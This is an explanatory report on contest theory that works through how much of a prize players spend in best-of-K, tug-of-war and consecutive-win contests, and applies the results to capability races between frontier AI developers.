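# Whether successive capability races between AI developers waste almost all of their rents

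## What a contest, a rent and an exchangeable rule are

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each player spends money or effort that it can't recover, win or lose, and the winner takes a prize. Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies these competitions. Corchón's *The theory of contests* lists cities bidding to host the Olympic Games, lawsuits, wars, lobbying and election campaigns as examples. An ordinary auction is not a contest, because the losing bidders keep their money.

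The oldest question in the field is how much of the prize's value the players collectively spend trying to win it. The question is topical because AI developers spend heavily on one generation of frontier models (the most capable models of the day) and then start at once on the next. If they are competing for a lasting lead, their total spending depends a good deal on how the results of successive rounds determine the final winner.

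### Rents, and where the idea comes from

The rent is the value of the prize to the winner before subtracting the costs of competing. If a monopoly licence will bring its holder $100 million in profit, the rent is $100 million, however much the applicants paid their lobbyists. Rent dissipation is the expected total effort of all players divided by the value of the prize. Two applicants who each spend $30 million on lobbying for that licence dissipate 60% of the rent.

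The idea goes back to Gordon Tullock's 1967 paper, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. Economists then measured the harm of monopoly by the trade that high prices prevent, and that harm looked tiny. Econlib puts the standard estimate for the United States in the 1950s at about 0.1% of national product. Economists did not count the monopolist's profit as a loss, since it only moved money from customers to owners. Tullock objected that people spend real resources on becoming the monopolist. *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) explains the point using the example of theft from Tullock's title. A theft only transfers money from the victim to the thief, but many would-be thieves put time and tools into planning thefts, and society loses whatever else they could have done with them. Anne Krueger named this kind of spending "rent seeking" in 1974. The early writers assumed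 that rivals would spend the whole rent. Tullock came to doubt this because he saw so little rent seeking relative to the size of the rents on offer, and his 1980 paper began the formal modelling that lets economists calculate a dissipation rate.

The study of multi-round competitions grew out of work on patents. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that an arbitrarily small head start can be enough to keep rivals out if a firm that is behind cannot leapfrog the leader. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) combined luck in research with rivals who react to each other during the race, which most earlier models had treated separately. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap between them closes.

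### A single battle

A battle is one round of a longer contest and has its own winner, like a set in a tennis match. Its success function is the rule that turns the players' efforts into their chances of winning. The simplest is the lottery, in which each player's chance equals its share of total effort, so a firm that spends 3 against a rival's 1 wins three times in four. In an all-pay auction, the opposite extreme, the firm that spends 3 wins for certain and both firms still pay. A lottery is a noisy battle because the firm that spends less can win by luck, while an all-pay auction has no noise. All-pay auctions lead to rather different results, which come later, and the examples until then use lotteries.

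Suppose two players fight one lottery battle for a prize of 1. A player who spends x against a rival's y expects

x/(x + y) − x.

If a player spends x and the rival spends y, spending slightly more raises the player's chance of winning at the rate y/(x + y)². The player keeps spending until that rate falls to 1, the cost of one more unit of effort. Both players face the same problem, so x = y, the condition becomes 1/(4x) = 1, and each spends 1/4. Each wins half the time, for an expected net gain of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Their total effort is 1/2, which uses up half the prize's value.

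Neither player can do better by raising its effort. A player who doubled its effort to 1/2 while the other stayed at 1/4 would win two times in three and expect 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, less than the 1/4 it expected before.

The share of the prize that players spend rises with the number of players and falls with noise. Corchón's general formula gives total effort of (n − 1)/n of the prize when n equal players enter a lottery, so two players spend half of it and ten spend 90%. If the contest is noisier, with each player's chance depending on the square root of its effort so that money counts for less, two players spend only a quarter of the prize.

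In a longer contest the two players often have different amounts riding on the same battle. Let one player gain a by winning and the other gain b. Solving the same problem with unequal stakes, the first player spends a²b/(a + b)², wins with probability a/(a + b), and expects a net gain of

a³/(a + b)².

With a = b = 1, this gives the 1/4 from above. The two players' efforts add up to ab/(a + b), which for a given sum of stakes is largest when the stakes are equal. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, shows that if the underdog's stake rises, both players try harder, but if the favourite's stake rises, the favourite tries harder and the underdog eases off. A good part of the theory of long contests follows from the lower total effort when stakes are unequal.

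### Battles in sequence

Most of the literature uses one of two rules to decide who wins a series of battles. In a best-of-K contest, the prize goes to the first player to win a majority of the K battles. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, gives the example of the men's final at Wimbledon, which goes to the first player to win three of a possible five sets. In a tug-of-war, the prize goes to the first player to lead by a fixed number of battles, called the margin. Klumpp (2021), in *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War*, points out that a tennis game becomes a tug-of-war with a margin of two when it reaches 40–all. Unlike a best-of-K contest, a tug-of-war has no maximum length, because the players can keep cancelling each other's wins.

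Working out how hard a player fights in the middle of such a contest requires two more terms. A player's continuation value is what it expects to gain from a given point onward, net of future effort. Its stake in the next battle is its continuation value if it wins minus its continuation value if it loses.

Konrad's example illustrates both. Take a best-of-three contest for a prize of 1, with lottery battles. If each player has won once, the last battle decides the prize. It is the same as the single battle above, so each player's continuation value is 1/4. Now suppose A leads by one win to nil. If A wins the next battle, it gets the prize, worth 1. If it loses, the score is level and its position is worth 1/4, so A's stake is 3/4. B gets nothing if it loses and a level score, worth 1/4, if it wins, so B's stake is 1/4. B's stake is small even though a loss would eliminate it, because a win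 only takes B to another even battle, on which it must spend again.

Under the payoff formula, with stakes of 3/4 and 1/4, A spends 9/64, B spends 3/64, and A wins three times in four. B's expected gain is only 1/64. Together they spend 3/16 on this battle, compared with the 1/2 they would spend at one win each. Economists call this the discouragement effect. Once one player is ahead and the other has little to gain from fighting on, both reduce their effort, since the leader no longer has to try very hard either.

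Continuation values also give a quick way to measure dissipation. One of the two players always wins the prize, so their total expected effort equals the value of the prize minus the sum of their continuation values at the start. If dissipation is nearly total, both players therefore expect to gain almost nothing when they enter.

### When the order of wins does not matter

A contest rule is exchangeable if two histories with the same wins in a different order lead to the same situation. *Multi-battle contests, finite automata, and the tug-of-war* (Ewerhart and Teichgräber, 2019) introduced the property, and *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) built a theory of rent dissipation on it.

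Write (A,A,B) for a history in which A wins two battles and then B wins one, and compare it with (A,B,A). In a best-of-five contest both leave A ahead by two wins to one, with the same battles to come. In a tug-of-war with a margin of three, both leave A one ahead. Nobody who joined at that point would need to ask in which order the wins came, and the players have no reason to care either. Both rules are exchangeable. (The contests have to be this long for the comparison to arise at all, since in a best-of-three A's first two wins would have settled the matter.)

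If the prize goes to the first player to win three battles in a row, B has a streak of one after (A,A,B), and A has a streak of one after (A,B,A). A has won two battles and B one in both cases, but B is ahead in the first and A in the second, so the consecutive-win rule is not exchangeable. Deng and colleagues compare it to deuce in tennis, which is only loosely similar. At deuce, a point for A followed by a point for B brings the players back to level, whereas under a two-in-a-row rule the same results leave B one win from the prize.

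The main theorem is that, when battles are noisy, exchangeable rules leave some fixed share of the prize unspent no matter how long the contest runs. Exchangeability is different from two properties that sound similar.

Exchangeability is different from symmetry. A rule is symmetric if swapping the players' names changes nothing, whether or not the order of wins matters. The three-in-a-row rule, for example, is symmetric but not exchangeable. A rule can also be exchangeable without being symmetric. If A needs two wins for the prize and B needs three, the rule favours A, but it is still exchangeable because (A,B) and (B,A) both leave A needing one more win and B two.

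The other is a lead that often changes hands. Symmetry and exchangeability are properties of the rule, so one can check them by reading it. How often the lead changes also depends on how hard the players choose to fight, so one has to solve for their behaviour first. The rules of a tug-of-war allow any number of reversals, but Deng and colleagues show that a player with a large enough lead is almost certain to win, even when the finishing line is still far off. A rule that breaks exchangeability does not necessarily produce reversals either. Suppose a contest is played to three points, with the first battle worth two points and every later one worth one. Order matters here, since (A,B) puts A ahead and (B,A) puts B ahead, but the extra point makes the first winner's lead harder to overturn. According to Deng and colleagues, near-total spending requires a property they call transient dominance,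 which means that each player, including the eventual winner, will almost certainly be in a near-worthless position at some point before the contest ends.

### AI developers as players

The rivalry between AI developers has no written rules, so modeling it as a multi-battle contest requires deciding what counts as a battle, as effort and as the prize. The natural choice is to treat each generation of frontier models as a battle, won by the developer with the strongest model, and spending on research and computing as the effort. The prize is lasting dominance, which might be commercial (most of the market for a technology that many industries use) or strategic (a capability lead that rivals can no longer close).

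Most of this has precedent. Deng and colleagues apply their model to two firms fighting for dominance in a market built on an emerging technology, though their cases are Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the AI boom as a race in which the winner takes most of the market, and concludes that the race leads firms to commit too much capital relative to the social return. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the patent-race literature, including Harris and Vickers.

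Still, the spending is the only item in the mapping that is a plain fact. Treating each generation as having a single winner is a rough assumption, because developers release models at different dates and a model that is best at one task may be second at another. Treating each battle as a fresh start is also a rough assumption. In the theory, effort counts only in the battle for which a player spends it, and only the record of wins carries over, but a data centre built for one generation of models can also train the next.

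Deng and colleagues also assume that both players know all earlier results before each battle. But AI developers often keep their best systems in-house for a while. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) builds its model around this delay, so a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others and start to earn money only after a lag. A developer could be well behind without knowing it, and so have no reason yet to be discouraged. Deng and colleagues' proofs also cover only two players, while the frontier has more than two developers. In an early footnote, they describe the extension to more players as straightforward, but in their conclusion they offer it only as a conjecture.

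The standard model also assumes that a player who holds back keeps the money it did not spend. Klumpp studies the opposite case, where each side has a fixed budget that is worthless outside the contest, with the example of two start-ups whose founders spend investors' money and care only about winning. In the equilibrium Klumpp finds, both sides spend the same percentage of their remaining budget on each battle, and a player who falls behind has the same chance of winning the next battle as before. Outsiders can't easily tell how closely an AI developer fits this case, but a close fit would weaken the discouragement effect considerably.

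In the model, the prize also has a fixed value, the same for both players, and the winner collects it only at the end. But developers sell access to their AI models throughout the race, and the total they can win may depend on how much they spend.

The contest rule is the assumption that matters most for dissipation. An exchangeable rule is a fair approximation if a win in an early generation keeps its full weight because the customers, revenue and staff it brought carry over undiminished. A tally of past wins then describes a developer's position well enough. The approximation fails if a new technique can wipe out a lead that took several generations to build, because the most recent wins then count for more than the old ones.

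## Why best-of-K and tug-of-war rules leave part of the prize unspent

The discouragement effect changes total effort in two opposing ways. Once one player is ahead, both spend less. But because the leader's later battles are easier, getting ahead is valuable, so both players spend heavily while the score is level. Konrad treats the heavy early spending and the lighter later spending as parts of the same effect. Finding out which is stronger requires solving the contest backward from its last battle.

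*Team Contests with Multiple Pairwise Battles* (Fu, Lu and Pan, 2015) traces the effect to Harris and Vickers's model of research races, in which even an accidental early lead can make the lagging firm concede too soon. Economists have known about the effect since that work, but they took longer to work out how much of the prize it leaves unspent over a whole contest.

### A best-of-three, from back to front

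In the earlier best-of-three contest with lottery battles and a prize of 1, when the score is one win to nil, the trailing player's position is worth 1/64 and the leader's stake is 3/4. Even if the leader loses the next battle, it has the 1/4 that a level score is worth. It expects to gain another (3/4)³ = 27/64 from the battle, so its position is worth 43/64.

In the first battle, then, a win leads to a position worth 43/64 and a loss to one worth 1/64. Each player has a stake of 42/64, almost two-thirds of the prize, in a battle that can't settle the contest. With equal stakes, each spends a quarter of its stake, or 21/128, and expects to gain another quarter. So each player expects

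1/64 + 21/128 = 23/128

from the contest as a whole. Together they expect 46/128, and their total effort is the rest of the prize:

1 − 46/128 = 41/64, or 64.1%.

A best-of-three contest uses up about 64% of the prize, only 14 percentage points more than a single lottery battle. Most of the effort comes early. On average, the players spend 21/64 of the prize on the first battle, 12/64 on the second and 8/64 on the third. They spend half the prize on the third battle when they reach it, but that happens only one time in four. The winner of the first battle wins the prize seven times in eight.

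### The same battles held all at once

Klumpp and Polborn (2005), in *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, used the same example to explain why presidential candidates spend so much in New Hampshire, which has 0.4% of the country's population. They apparently do so because its primary comes first. In the model, two candidates compete for a party's nomination in an odd number of states, and whoever wins a majority of them is the nominee. Each state is a noisy battle, and the candidates see each result before they spend on the next state.

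Klumpp and Polborn compared sequential primaries with a national primary day, on which every state votes at once. With three states, candidates spend 41/64 of the prize in the sequential version and 3/4 in the simultaneous one. Simultaneous spending rises to 15/16 of the prize with five states and to all of it with seven or more. Both versions have the same battles and majority rule, but only in the sequential version do candidates know the earlier results. Since that is the only difference, the saving must come from that knowledge.

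A national primary day is wasteful because of the law of large numbers. If there are many states and one candidate spends slightly more in all of them, that candidate wins only slightly more than half the states on average but is almost certain to win a majority. The whole election then works like an all-pay auction, even though the result in each state is partly random.

In Klumpp and Polborn's calculations, total spending in a sequence of state votes is the same to three decimal places with 19, 49 or 99 states. They therefore reject the explanation that a sequence is cheaper simply because it often ends before the last states vote. If that were the main reason, doubling the number of states would raise spending a good deal, since it also roughly doubles the number of wins a candidate needs.

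The saving depends on competitors knowing who is ahead, so AI developers who can't see each other's best systems are more like primary candidates when every state votes on the same day than when states vote one after another.

Klumpp and Polborn cite suggestive evidence from the 1980 Republican primaries, in which George Bush and Ronald Reagan put about three-quarters of their budgets into states that voted before 31 March, though those states had less than a fifth of the delegates. Spending is even more lopsided in the model with 49 states and lottery battles, where over three-quarters of it goes to the first two states. A noisier version, in which a candidate's chances depend on the square root of spending, spreads the same share over the first seven.

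Klumpp and Polborn also looked at ten nomination races between 1976 and 2004 in which no sitting president was running. The New Hampshire winner became the nominee in six. If momentum exists, nominees should also win a larger share of the late primaries than of the early ones. Their table shows this in seven of the ten races, although their text gives six. But most of these races began with more than two serious candidates, and a nominee will win more often once the others have dropped out for any reason. Voters in later states may also prefer candidates who have been winning. Klumpp and Polborn discuss that explanation and don't claim to match the data closely.

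### Longer series

Extending the series beyond three battles doesn't raise total effort. With lottery battles, effort uses up 63.8% of the prize in a best-of-five contest and 63.1% in a best-of-seven.

In a best-of-five, a player who is two-nil down needs three wins in a row. Winning the next round would only leave it in the same position as a player one-nil down in a best-of-three, which is worth 1/64 of the prize. The leader would hold a position worth 43/64 of the prize after a loss and would take the whole prize after a win, so its stake is 21/64. The leader therefore spends 21 times as much as the trailing player and wins the round 21 times in 22. The trailing player's position is worth about 0.00003 of the prize.

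Best-of-five players spend more on the first battle than best-of-three players, 34.9% of the prize compared with 32.8%, because a first win is worth more to them. But they spend less on the second battle, 14.6% compared with 18.8%, and the later battles don't make up the difference.

### Solving the tug-of-war

A tug-of-war looks more wasteful than a best-of-K contest because it has no maximum length. With a winning margin of one, it is a single battle, so the players spend half the prize.

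Let w be each player's continuation value when the score is level. A player who is one battle ahead gets the prize of 1 if it wins the next battle and returns to w if it loses, so its stake is 1 − w. The trailing player gets w if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its stake is w. The stakes add up to 1, so the payoff formula for a lottery battle gives the leader's position a value of w + (1 − w)³ and the trailing player's a value of w³.

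At a level score, each player expects what a loser gets plus a quarter of the difference between winning and losing:

w = ¾w³ + ¼[w + (1 − w)³].

This simplifies to (w − 1)(2w² + 5w − 1) = 0. The root w = 1 would give both players the whole prize, which is impossible, so w = (√33 − 5)/4, or about 0.186. Total effort is 1 − 2w, or 62.8% of the prize. The leader wins the next battle with probability 1 − w, or about 0.81.

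For larger margins it is easier to follow the ratio of the players' stakes. Let r be the leader's stake divided by the trailing player's. In a lottery battle, r is also the ratio of their efforts, and so the leader's odds of winning. If the leader wins and its lead grows by one, the ratio becomes s, where

s²/(s + 2) = r(1 + 2r).

Each side of this equation is the leader's gain when its lead grows by one, divided by the trailing player's loss. Suppose the leader wins the next battle with probability p and the trailing player wins with probability q = 1 − p. The leader's current value then lies a fraction p² of the way from its value after a loss to its value after a win. If the leader wins, it gains the remaining 1 − p² of its stake, and the trailing player loses q² of its own. The ratio is therefore r(1 − p²)/q², which equals r(1 + 2r). The same ratio, calculated from the larger lead for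 the step back down, is s²/(s + 2).

When the score is level, r is 1. Putting that into the equation gives r = 4.37 for a lead of one, 44.5 for a lead of two and about 4,000 for a lead of three. The leader's chance of winning the next battle is therefore 0.81 with a lead of one, 0.98 with a lead of two and 0.9998 with a lead of three.

The equation does not include the margin needed to win. Klumpp and Polborn proved in an appendix that the odds in the next battle at a given lead are the same whatever the margin, provided the contest is still open. A player who is two behind in a race to get 35 ahead has the same 2% chance in the next battle as a player who is two behind in a race to get three ahead. The more distant finishing line does not encourage the first player, because catching up would only return it to a level score, where both players again spend heavily, in proportion to what a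 level score is worth.

With a margin of three, total effort is 63.2% of the prize. Raising the margin to four adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point, and larger margins add even less. About 69% of the effort goes into battles fought when the score is level, 30% into battles where one player is one win ahead, and 1% into the rest. The contest takes at least three battles and could last forever, but the average is 3.5.

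The table gives results for lottery battles, calculated for this report from the payoff formula. The players' expected gains in the best-of-K rows match those in Klumpp and Polborn's table.

| Rule | Fewest battles needed | Total effort, % of prize | Chance that the first battle's winner takes the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single battle | 1 | 50.0 | 100% |
| Best-of-three | 2 | 64.1 | 87.5% |
| Best-of-five | 3 | 63.8 | 90.3% |
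| Best-of-seven | 4 | 63.1 | 90.7% |
| Tug-of-war, margin 2 | 2 | 62.8 | 90.7% |
| Tug-of-war, margin 3 | 3 | 63.2 | 90.5% |
| Tug-of-war, margin 10 | 10 | 63.2 | 90.5% |

### Noisier battles

A lead of two is so decisive here partly because the outcome of a lottery battle responds strongly to spending. Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan (2020), in *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War*, studied a version in which trailing players hold on for longer. Each player's chance of winning a battle still depends on their share of total effort, but the cost of effort rises with its square, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. They proved that this contest has exactly one equilibrium in which effort depends only on the current lead. In it, both players make some effort until the last battle, the leader always makes more, and their combined effort falls as the lead grows.

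If cost rises with the square of effort, effort rises with the square root of the money spent, so the game is equivalent to one of the cases that Klumpp and Polborn computed, in which success depends on the square root of spending. Solving it with the equations of Karagözoğlu and colleagues gives the leader a 0.61 chance of winning the next battle when one ahead, 0.71 when two ahead and 0.80 when three ahead. The trailing player wins a fair number of battles, and the lead can change several times.

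Even so, the players spend less in total, using up about 55% of the prize in a long contest of square-root battles, compared with 63% for lottery battles. The laggard is less discouraged, but both players have less reason to spend when the score is level, because extra spending improves their odds less. A race in which the laggard often comes back is therefore not necessarily more wasteful. Lengthening the contest does raise spending more when battles are noisy, since a single square-root battle uses up only 25% of the prize.

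### A ceiling for every contest that can end

These examples all assume a particular formula for the battles, but Deng and colleagues proved results for a family of noisy battles in which only the ratio of the two efforts matters and extra effort brings diminishing returns. The family includes the lottery and its square-root version but not the all-pay auction. Deng and colleagues also assume that the players are equally able, value the prize equally and gain nothing from winning a battle except a better position in the contest.

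Their Theorem 1 applies to any contest rule, exchangeable or not, as long as some finite run of results can end the contest. Let φ be the share of its stake that each of two evenly matched players expects to keep after paying for its effort, and let L be the smallest number of battles in which the contest can end. Then total effort is less than

(1 − φ^L) × the value of the prize.

The proof adds the two players' continuation values together. Before any battle, this sum is more than φ times the larger of the two sums that can follow the battle. This is because the player with the larger stake keeps at least a share φ of that stake. It would keep exactly φ against a rival with an equal stake, and its actual rival has less to fight for. At the end of the contest the winner has the whole prize, so the sum equals the prize. If the shortest route to the end takes L battles, applying the bound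 to each battle on that route shows that the players together expect more than φ^L of the prize at the start.

For lottery battles φ is 1/4, so the ceiling on the share of the prize spent is 75% for a single battle, 93.75% for a best-of-three and 98.4% for a tug-of-war with a margin of three. With a margin of ten the ceiling is 99.9999%, although the players spend only 63.2%. Theorem 1 therefore shows that no such contest wastes the entire prize, but it gives almost no indication of how much is left unspent in a long one. Because it covers every rule, it also can't explain why exchangeable rules in particular should leave any of the prize unspent.

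### Why a larger margin doesn't help

Deng and colleagues get a much lower ceiling for the tug-of-war by following what happens to a lead. Here they consider equilibria in which both players use the same strategy and base their effort only on the current score. Each margin has exactly one such equilibrium.

By Lemma 2, each time the leader wins, its stake grows relative to the trailing player's. The win multiplies the ratio of their stakes by two factors, both greater than one because the players always use up part of what they are fighting over. With lottery battles, the factors for the move from a level score to a lead of one are 3 and about 1.46, whose product is the 4.37 found above.

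By Proposition 2, a large enough lead makes victory almost certain, however far away the finishing line is. Lemma 2 shows that beyond some fixed lead, the leader keeps more than half of its stake in every battle. From there, each further win cuts the gap between the leader's continuation value and the full prize by at least a fixed proportion. The leader's position is eventually worth nearly the whole prize, which is possible only if the leader is nearly certain to win. With lottery battles, the threshold is a lead of one, where the leader keeps 66% of its stake.

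Theorem 2 gives a ceiling on how much of the prize players spend in a tug-of-war. At the start, each player can expect to keep a fixed share, whatever lead is required to win. That share depends on how noisy the battles are, but making the contest longer can't push it to zero.

The proof depends on the gaps between a player's continuation values, ordered from losing to winning. Each gap determines the next. If a player keeps a share k of its stake at some score, the gap above its value at that score is (1 − k)/k times the gap below. With lottery battles, this multiplier is 3 at a level score, 0.51 at a lead of one, 0.045 at a lead of two and almost zero after that.

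If the space just below the level rung is 1 unit, the spaces above it are 3, 1.53 and 0.07 units, and then almost nothing. The climb from a level score to the prize is therefore at most about 4.6 units, however many rungs there are. A level score is worth at least 1 unit, the distance down to the next rung, so it is worth at least 1/5.6 of the prize, or 17.9%. Since each player keeps at least that much, the two together spend at most 64.3% of the prize. Other noisy battles have different multipliers, but these still fall below one after some fixed lead, so the sum of the spaces stays finite.

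For lottery battles, Klumpp and Polborn had already proved a slightly tighter limit of about 63.2%, using a different method that starts from the solution for a margin of two. Deng and colleagues show that the result doesn't depend on the lottery formula. They also extend it to some battles outside their original family, including any battle from that family mixed with a coin toss, so that effort sometimes makes no difference.

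### Why an early win never loses its effect

The order of wins doesn't matter in either the tug-of-war or the best-of-K contest, and Deng and colleagues show that this alone makes early results permanent.

Suppose A wins the first battle of a best-of-five and B wins the second. Each player now needs two more wins, as at the start of a best-of-three. The winner of the third battle will therefore be in the same position as a player leading one to nil in a best-of-three, which is worth 43/64, and the loser's position will be worth 1/64. A's stake in the third battle is the difference, 42/64.

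After three battles, A's win in the first battle is again worth 42/64. This is the difference between the history (A,A,B), in which A leads by two to one, and (B,A,B), in which B won the first battle instead and A trails by one to two.

The two amounts must be equal because, when order doesn't matter, moving a result from the end of the history to the beginning changes nothing. Changing the oldest result therefore has the same effect on a player's position as changing the newest. This holds even after two hundred battles, if the contest is still open. But under a rule that wipes out a streak after one loss, an old win can stop having any effect.

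When old wins keep their full weight, a lead can grow without limit, and a trailing player has to win back every battle it has lost to draw level. Luck in the first few rounds can therefore determine how hard both sides fight in the rest.

### How far the result extends

Proposition 3 proves a narrower version of this argument for long exchangeable contests. It covers a sequence of contests that treat both players alike, in which each contest extends the one before. If each player wins one of the first two battles of the longer contest, they must then be in the same position as at the start of the shorter one. A best-of-seven extends a best-of-five in this way, because after one win each, both players need three more. A tug-of-war extends itself, because one win each returns the players to a tie.

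The proposition also requires the players' expected gain at the start to approach a limit as the contests get longer. If it does, the limit is at least a fixed positive share of the prize, and that share again depends only on the battles.

Deng and colleagues consider a player who wins every battle from the start. If that player loses one, the loss cancels one of its wins, and the players are in the next shorter contest with the lead reduced by one. This links the continuation values in each contest to those in the next shorter one. They add up the leader's gains over this chain of contests, separating battles with very unequal stakes from the others. When stakes are very unequal, the leader already keeps more than half of its stake, so it has little left to gain. In the other battles, the leader's gain from winning is at most a fixed multiple of the trailing player's. Most terms in the sum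 cancel, leaving a lower limit on the players' average starting gain across all the contests in the chain.

The result limits average spending, which is weaker than a limit on each contest. If the starting gains never settled, the proof would still allow players to spend nearly the whole prize in an occasional long contest, though not in every contest beyond some point in the chain. Ruling out those exceptions requires assuming that the gains settle. Klumpp and Polborn needed a similar assumption to link long primaries to the tug-of-war. The assumption looks safe for lottery battles, since the computed gains barely change after the first few lengths.

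Ewerhart and Teichgräber reached a compatible conclusion by a different route. They showed that every exchangeable contest that meets two further conditions has at most two phases. In the first, the players never return to a score they have left. The second is a tie-break structured like a tug-of-war, in which they can return to any undecided score. A single game of tennis has both phases, with the tie-break beginning at deuce. A best-of-K contest has only the first phase, and a tug-of-war has only the second.

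They then asked which contest gets the most effort out of the players. They found, partly by proof and partly by computation, that it is always a race to a fixed number of wins, or best-of-K contest, and that the best length increases with noise. Klumpp and Polborn's figures fit this. With lottery battles, the best-of-three uses up the most of the prize among their sequential contests, while with square-root battles the highest figure in their table is for 19 states. A tug-of-war is usually best only if the designer has to keep the rule simple. If a simple rule is one with few undecided positions, the lottery case shows why. A tug-of-war with a margin of two has three such positions and uses up 62.8% of the prize, while a best-of-three needs four to reach 64.1%.

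If players always spend the most in a race, out of all the contests in the class, then two equal players fighting lottery battles under any of these rules would spend at most 41/64 of the prize, the figure for the best-of-three, however long the contest lasts.

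## How nearly all of the prize is spent when leads do not last

If spending stays low because old wins always count, a rule that cancels them might raise it. The simplest contest with such a rule is the consecutive-win contest, in which a player must win K battles in a row and one loss resets its count to zero. Deng and colleagues prove that total effort approaches the full value of the prize as K grows, even though chance affects the outcome of every battle.

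### Two wins in a row

When K = 2, a player must win two lottery battles in a row to take the prize of 1. The winner of the first battle leads with a streak of one. If the leader loses the next battle, the other player becomes the leader with a streak of one.

Let w be the value of the leader's position and u the value of the trailing player's. The leader gets 1 by winning and u by losing, so its stake is 1 − u. The trailing player gets w by winning and nothing by losing, so its stake is w. The payoff formula for a lottery battle then gives

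w = u + (1 − u)³/(1 − u + w)² and u = w³/(1 − u + w)².

The solution is w = 9/19 for the leader and u = 1/19 for the trailing player. The leader's stake is 18/19 and the trailing player's is 9/19, so the leader wins two times in three. The leader keeps 4/9 of its stake, or 8/19, plus the 1/19 it would have after a loss. The trailing player keeps 1/9 of its stake, or 1/19.

In the opening battle, each player fights for the difference between 9/19 and 1/19, which is 8/19, and keeps a quarter of it. Each therefore expects 1/19 + 2/19 = 3/19 from the whole contest. Together the two players expect 6/19, so total effort is 1 − 6/19 = 13/19, or 68.4% of the prize.

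A tug-of-war with a margin of two also takes at least two battles, but its players spend only 62.8% of the prize. The only difference in the rules is that when the leader loses a battle, the tug-of-war returns to a level score, while here the trailing player goes straight into the lead.

### Longer streaks

For larger K, the ratio of the players' stakes is again the easiest thing to follow. If it is r at some streak and s after one more win, then with lottery battles

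s²/(s + 2) = r.

In the tug-of-war, the right-hand side was r(1 + 2r). The extra factor is missing here because a leader that loses ends up in the same position however long its streak was, and so does a trailing player that wins. By Lemma 3 in Deng and colleagues, each further win still tilts the contest towards the leader, but it multiplies the ratio of stakes by one factor instead of two.

The ratio is 1 when the score is level and rises to 2, 3.24, 4.63 and 6.14 after one, two, three and four wins in a row. In the tug-of-war, it is already about 4,000 at a lead of three. A player facing a streak of four still wins the next battle 14% of the time, while a player four behind in a tug-of-war has practically no chance.

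The growing ratio also explains why total spending approaches the value of the prize. A leader one win short of the prize has a stake of less than 1, since it can't gain more than the prize. The trailing player's stake is the value of a streak of one, which it gets if it wins, while it gets nothing if it loses. The ratio of the leader's stake to the trailing player's grows without limit as K rises, so the value of a streak of one must shrink towards zero. A level score is worth even less, so neither player expects to gain much at the start. In a tug-of-war the same ratio also grows without limit, but there it means only that a player on the brink of defeat has almost nothing to fight for.

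The table applies the recursion in Deng and colleagues' appendix to lottery battles.

| Wins in a row needed | Total effort, % of prize | Average number of battles | Chance that the first battle's winner takes the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.4 | 2.5 | 75.0% |
| 3 | 78.2 | 4.3 | 67.1% |
| 4 | 83.8 | 6.2 | 63.2% |
| 5 | 87.3 | 8.2 | 61.0% |
| 10 | 94.3 | 18.7 | 56.5% |
| 20 | 97.4 | 40.3 | 54.1% |

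The last column illustrates Proposition 5, which says that a lead of any given size stops predicting the final winner once K is large enough. A leader may be the favourite in every battle and still be unlikely to win all the battles it needs. But convergence is slow, and at K = 20 the winner of the first battle still has a slight edge.

Players in these contests spend fairly little on each battle. When a player needs ten wins in a row, the two players together spend under 3% of the prize on the first battle, compared with 33% in a best-of-three. Over the whole contest they average 5% per battle. They still spend almost all of the prize because they fight so many battles and early wins don't let them ease off.

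If each generation of frontier models is one battle, a contest that requires ten wins in a row would last about 19 generations on average. Raising total effort above 95% of the prize would require twelve wins in a row, which would take about 23 generations. A race that ends within five or six generations therefore can't be very close to the limit in Theorem 3, even if every loss wipes out the leader's advantage.

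### Transient dominance

Deng and colleagues generalise from the consecutive-win contest with the property they call transient dominance. Its exact definition starts with a small number ε, such as 0.01. An equilibrium has the property if it meets two conditions:

- For each player there is a set of weak positions, all before the end of the contest, in which that player's continuation value is at most ε times the prize.
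- With probability at least 1 − ε, the contest passes through both a weak position for A and a weak position for B.

Theorem 4 shows that if an equilibrium has this property, total effort is more than 1 − 4ε of the prize. Conversely, if total effort is more than 1 − ε of the prize, the equilibrium has the property.

To prove the first half, consider the first time A enters one of its weak positions. Until then A has only spent, because neither side receives anything before the end. From then on A's expected payoff is at most ε. The probability that A never enters a weak position is also at most ε, and in that case it can win at most the whole prize. A's expected payoff at the start is therefore at most ε + ε = 2ε. The same holds for B, so together they expect at most 4ε and spend the rest of the prize. If ε is 0.01, they spend at least 96% of it.

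This argument requires that the players earn nothing along the way and that a player in a weak position correctly judges how little it can expect to gain. It does not depend on the formula used for the battles.

The second half is much less informative than it looks, because it only restates the fact that players who together spend nearly the whole prize expect to gain almost nothing. If total effort exceeds 1 − ε, the players' expected gains at the start add up to less than ε, so the starting point is itself a weak position for both of them. Every contest passes through its starting point, so both conditions hold, which completes the proof.

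Deng and colleagues interpret the property as meaning that a player's lead "will almost certainly be reversed", but the proof doesn't establish that near-total spending requires reversals. They acknowledge in a footnote that both players may be weak at once, and treat spending in that case as already close to total. Their abstract for a seminar on the paper states only a sufficient condition.

Players in the twenty-in-a-row contest spend 97.4% of the prize, even though one player never leads in 15% of contests. In those contests, the winner of the first battle also wins the next nineteen. The incumbency model below gives a sharper example.

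### Random resets

Chance can also make leads short-lived in a tug-of-war. In Theorem 5, after each battle that doesn't end the contest, the score returns to level with probability p, whatever the lead was. This could represent a new technique that makes everyone's accumulated know-how obsolete. Deng and colleagues show that for any p between 0 and 1, however small, total effort approaches the whole prize as the lead needed to win grows.

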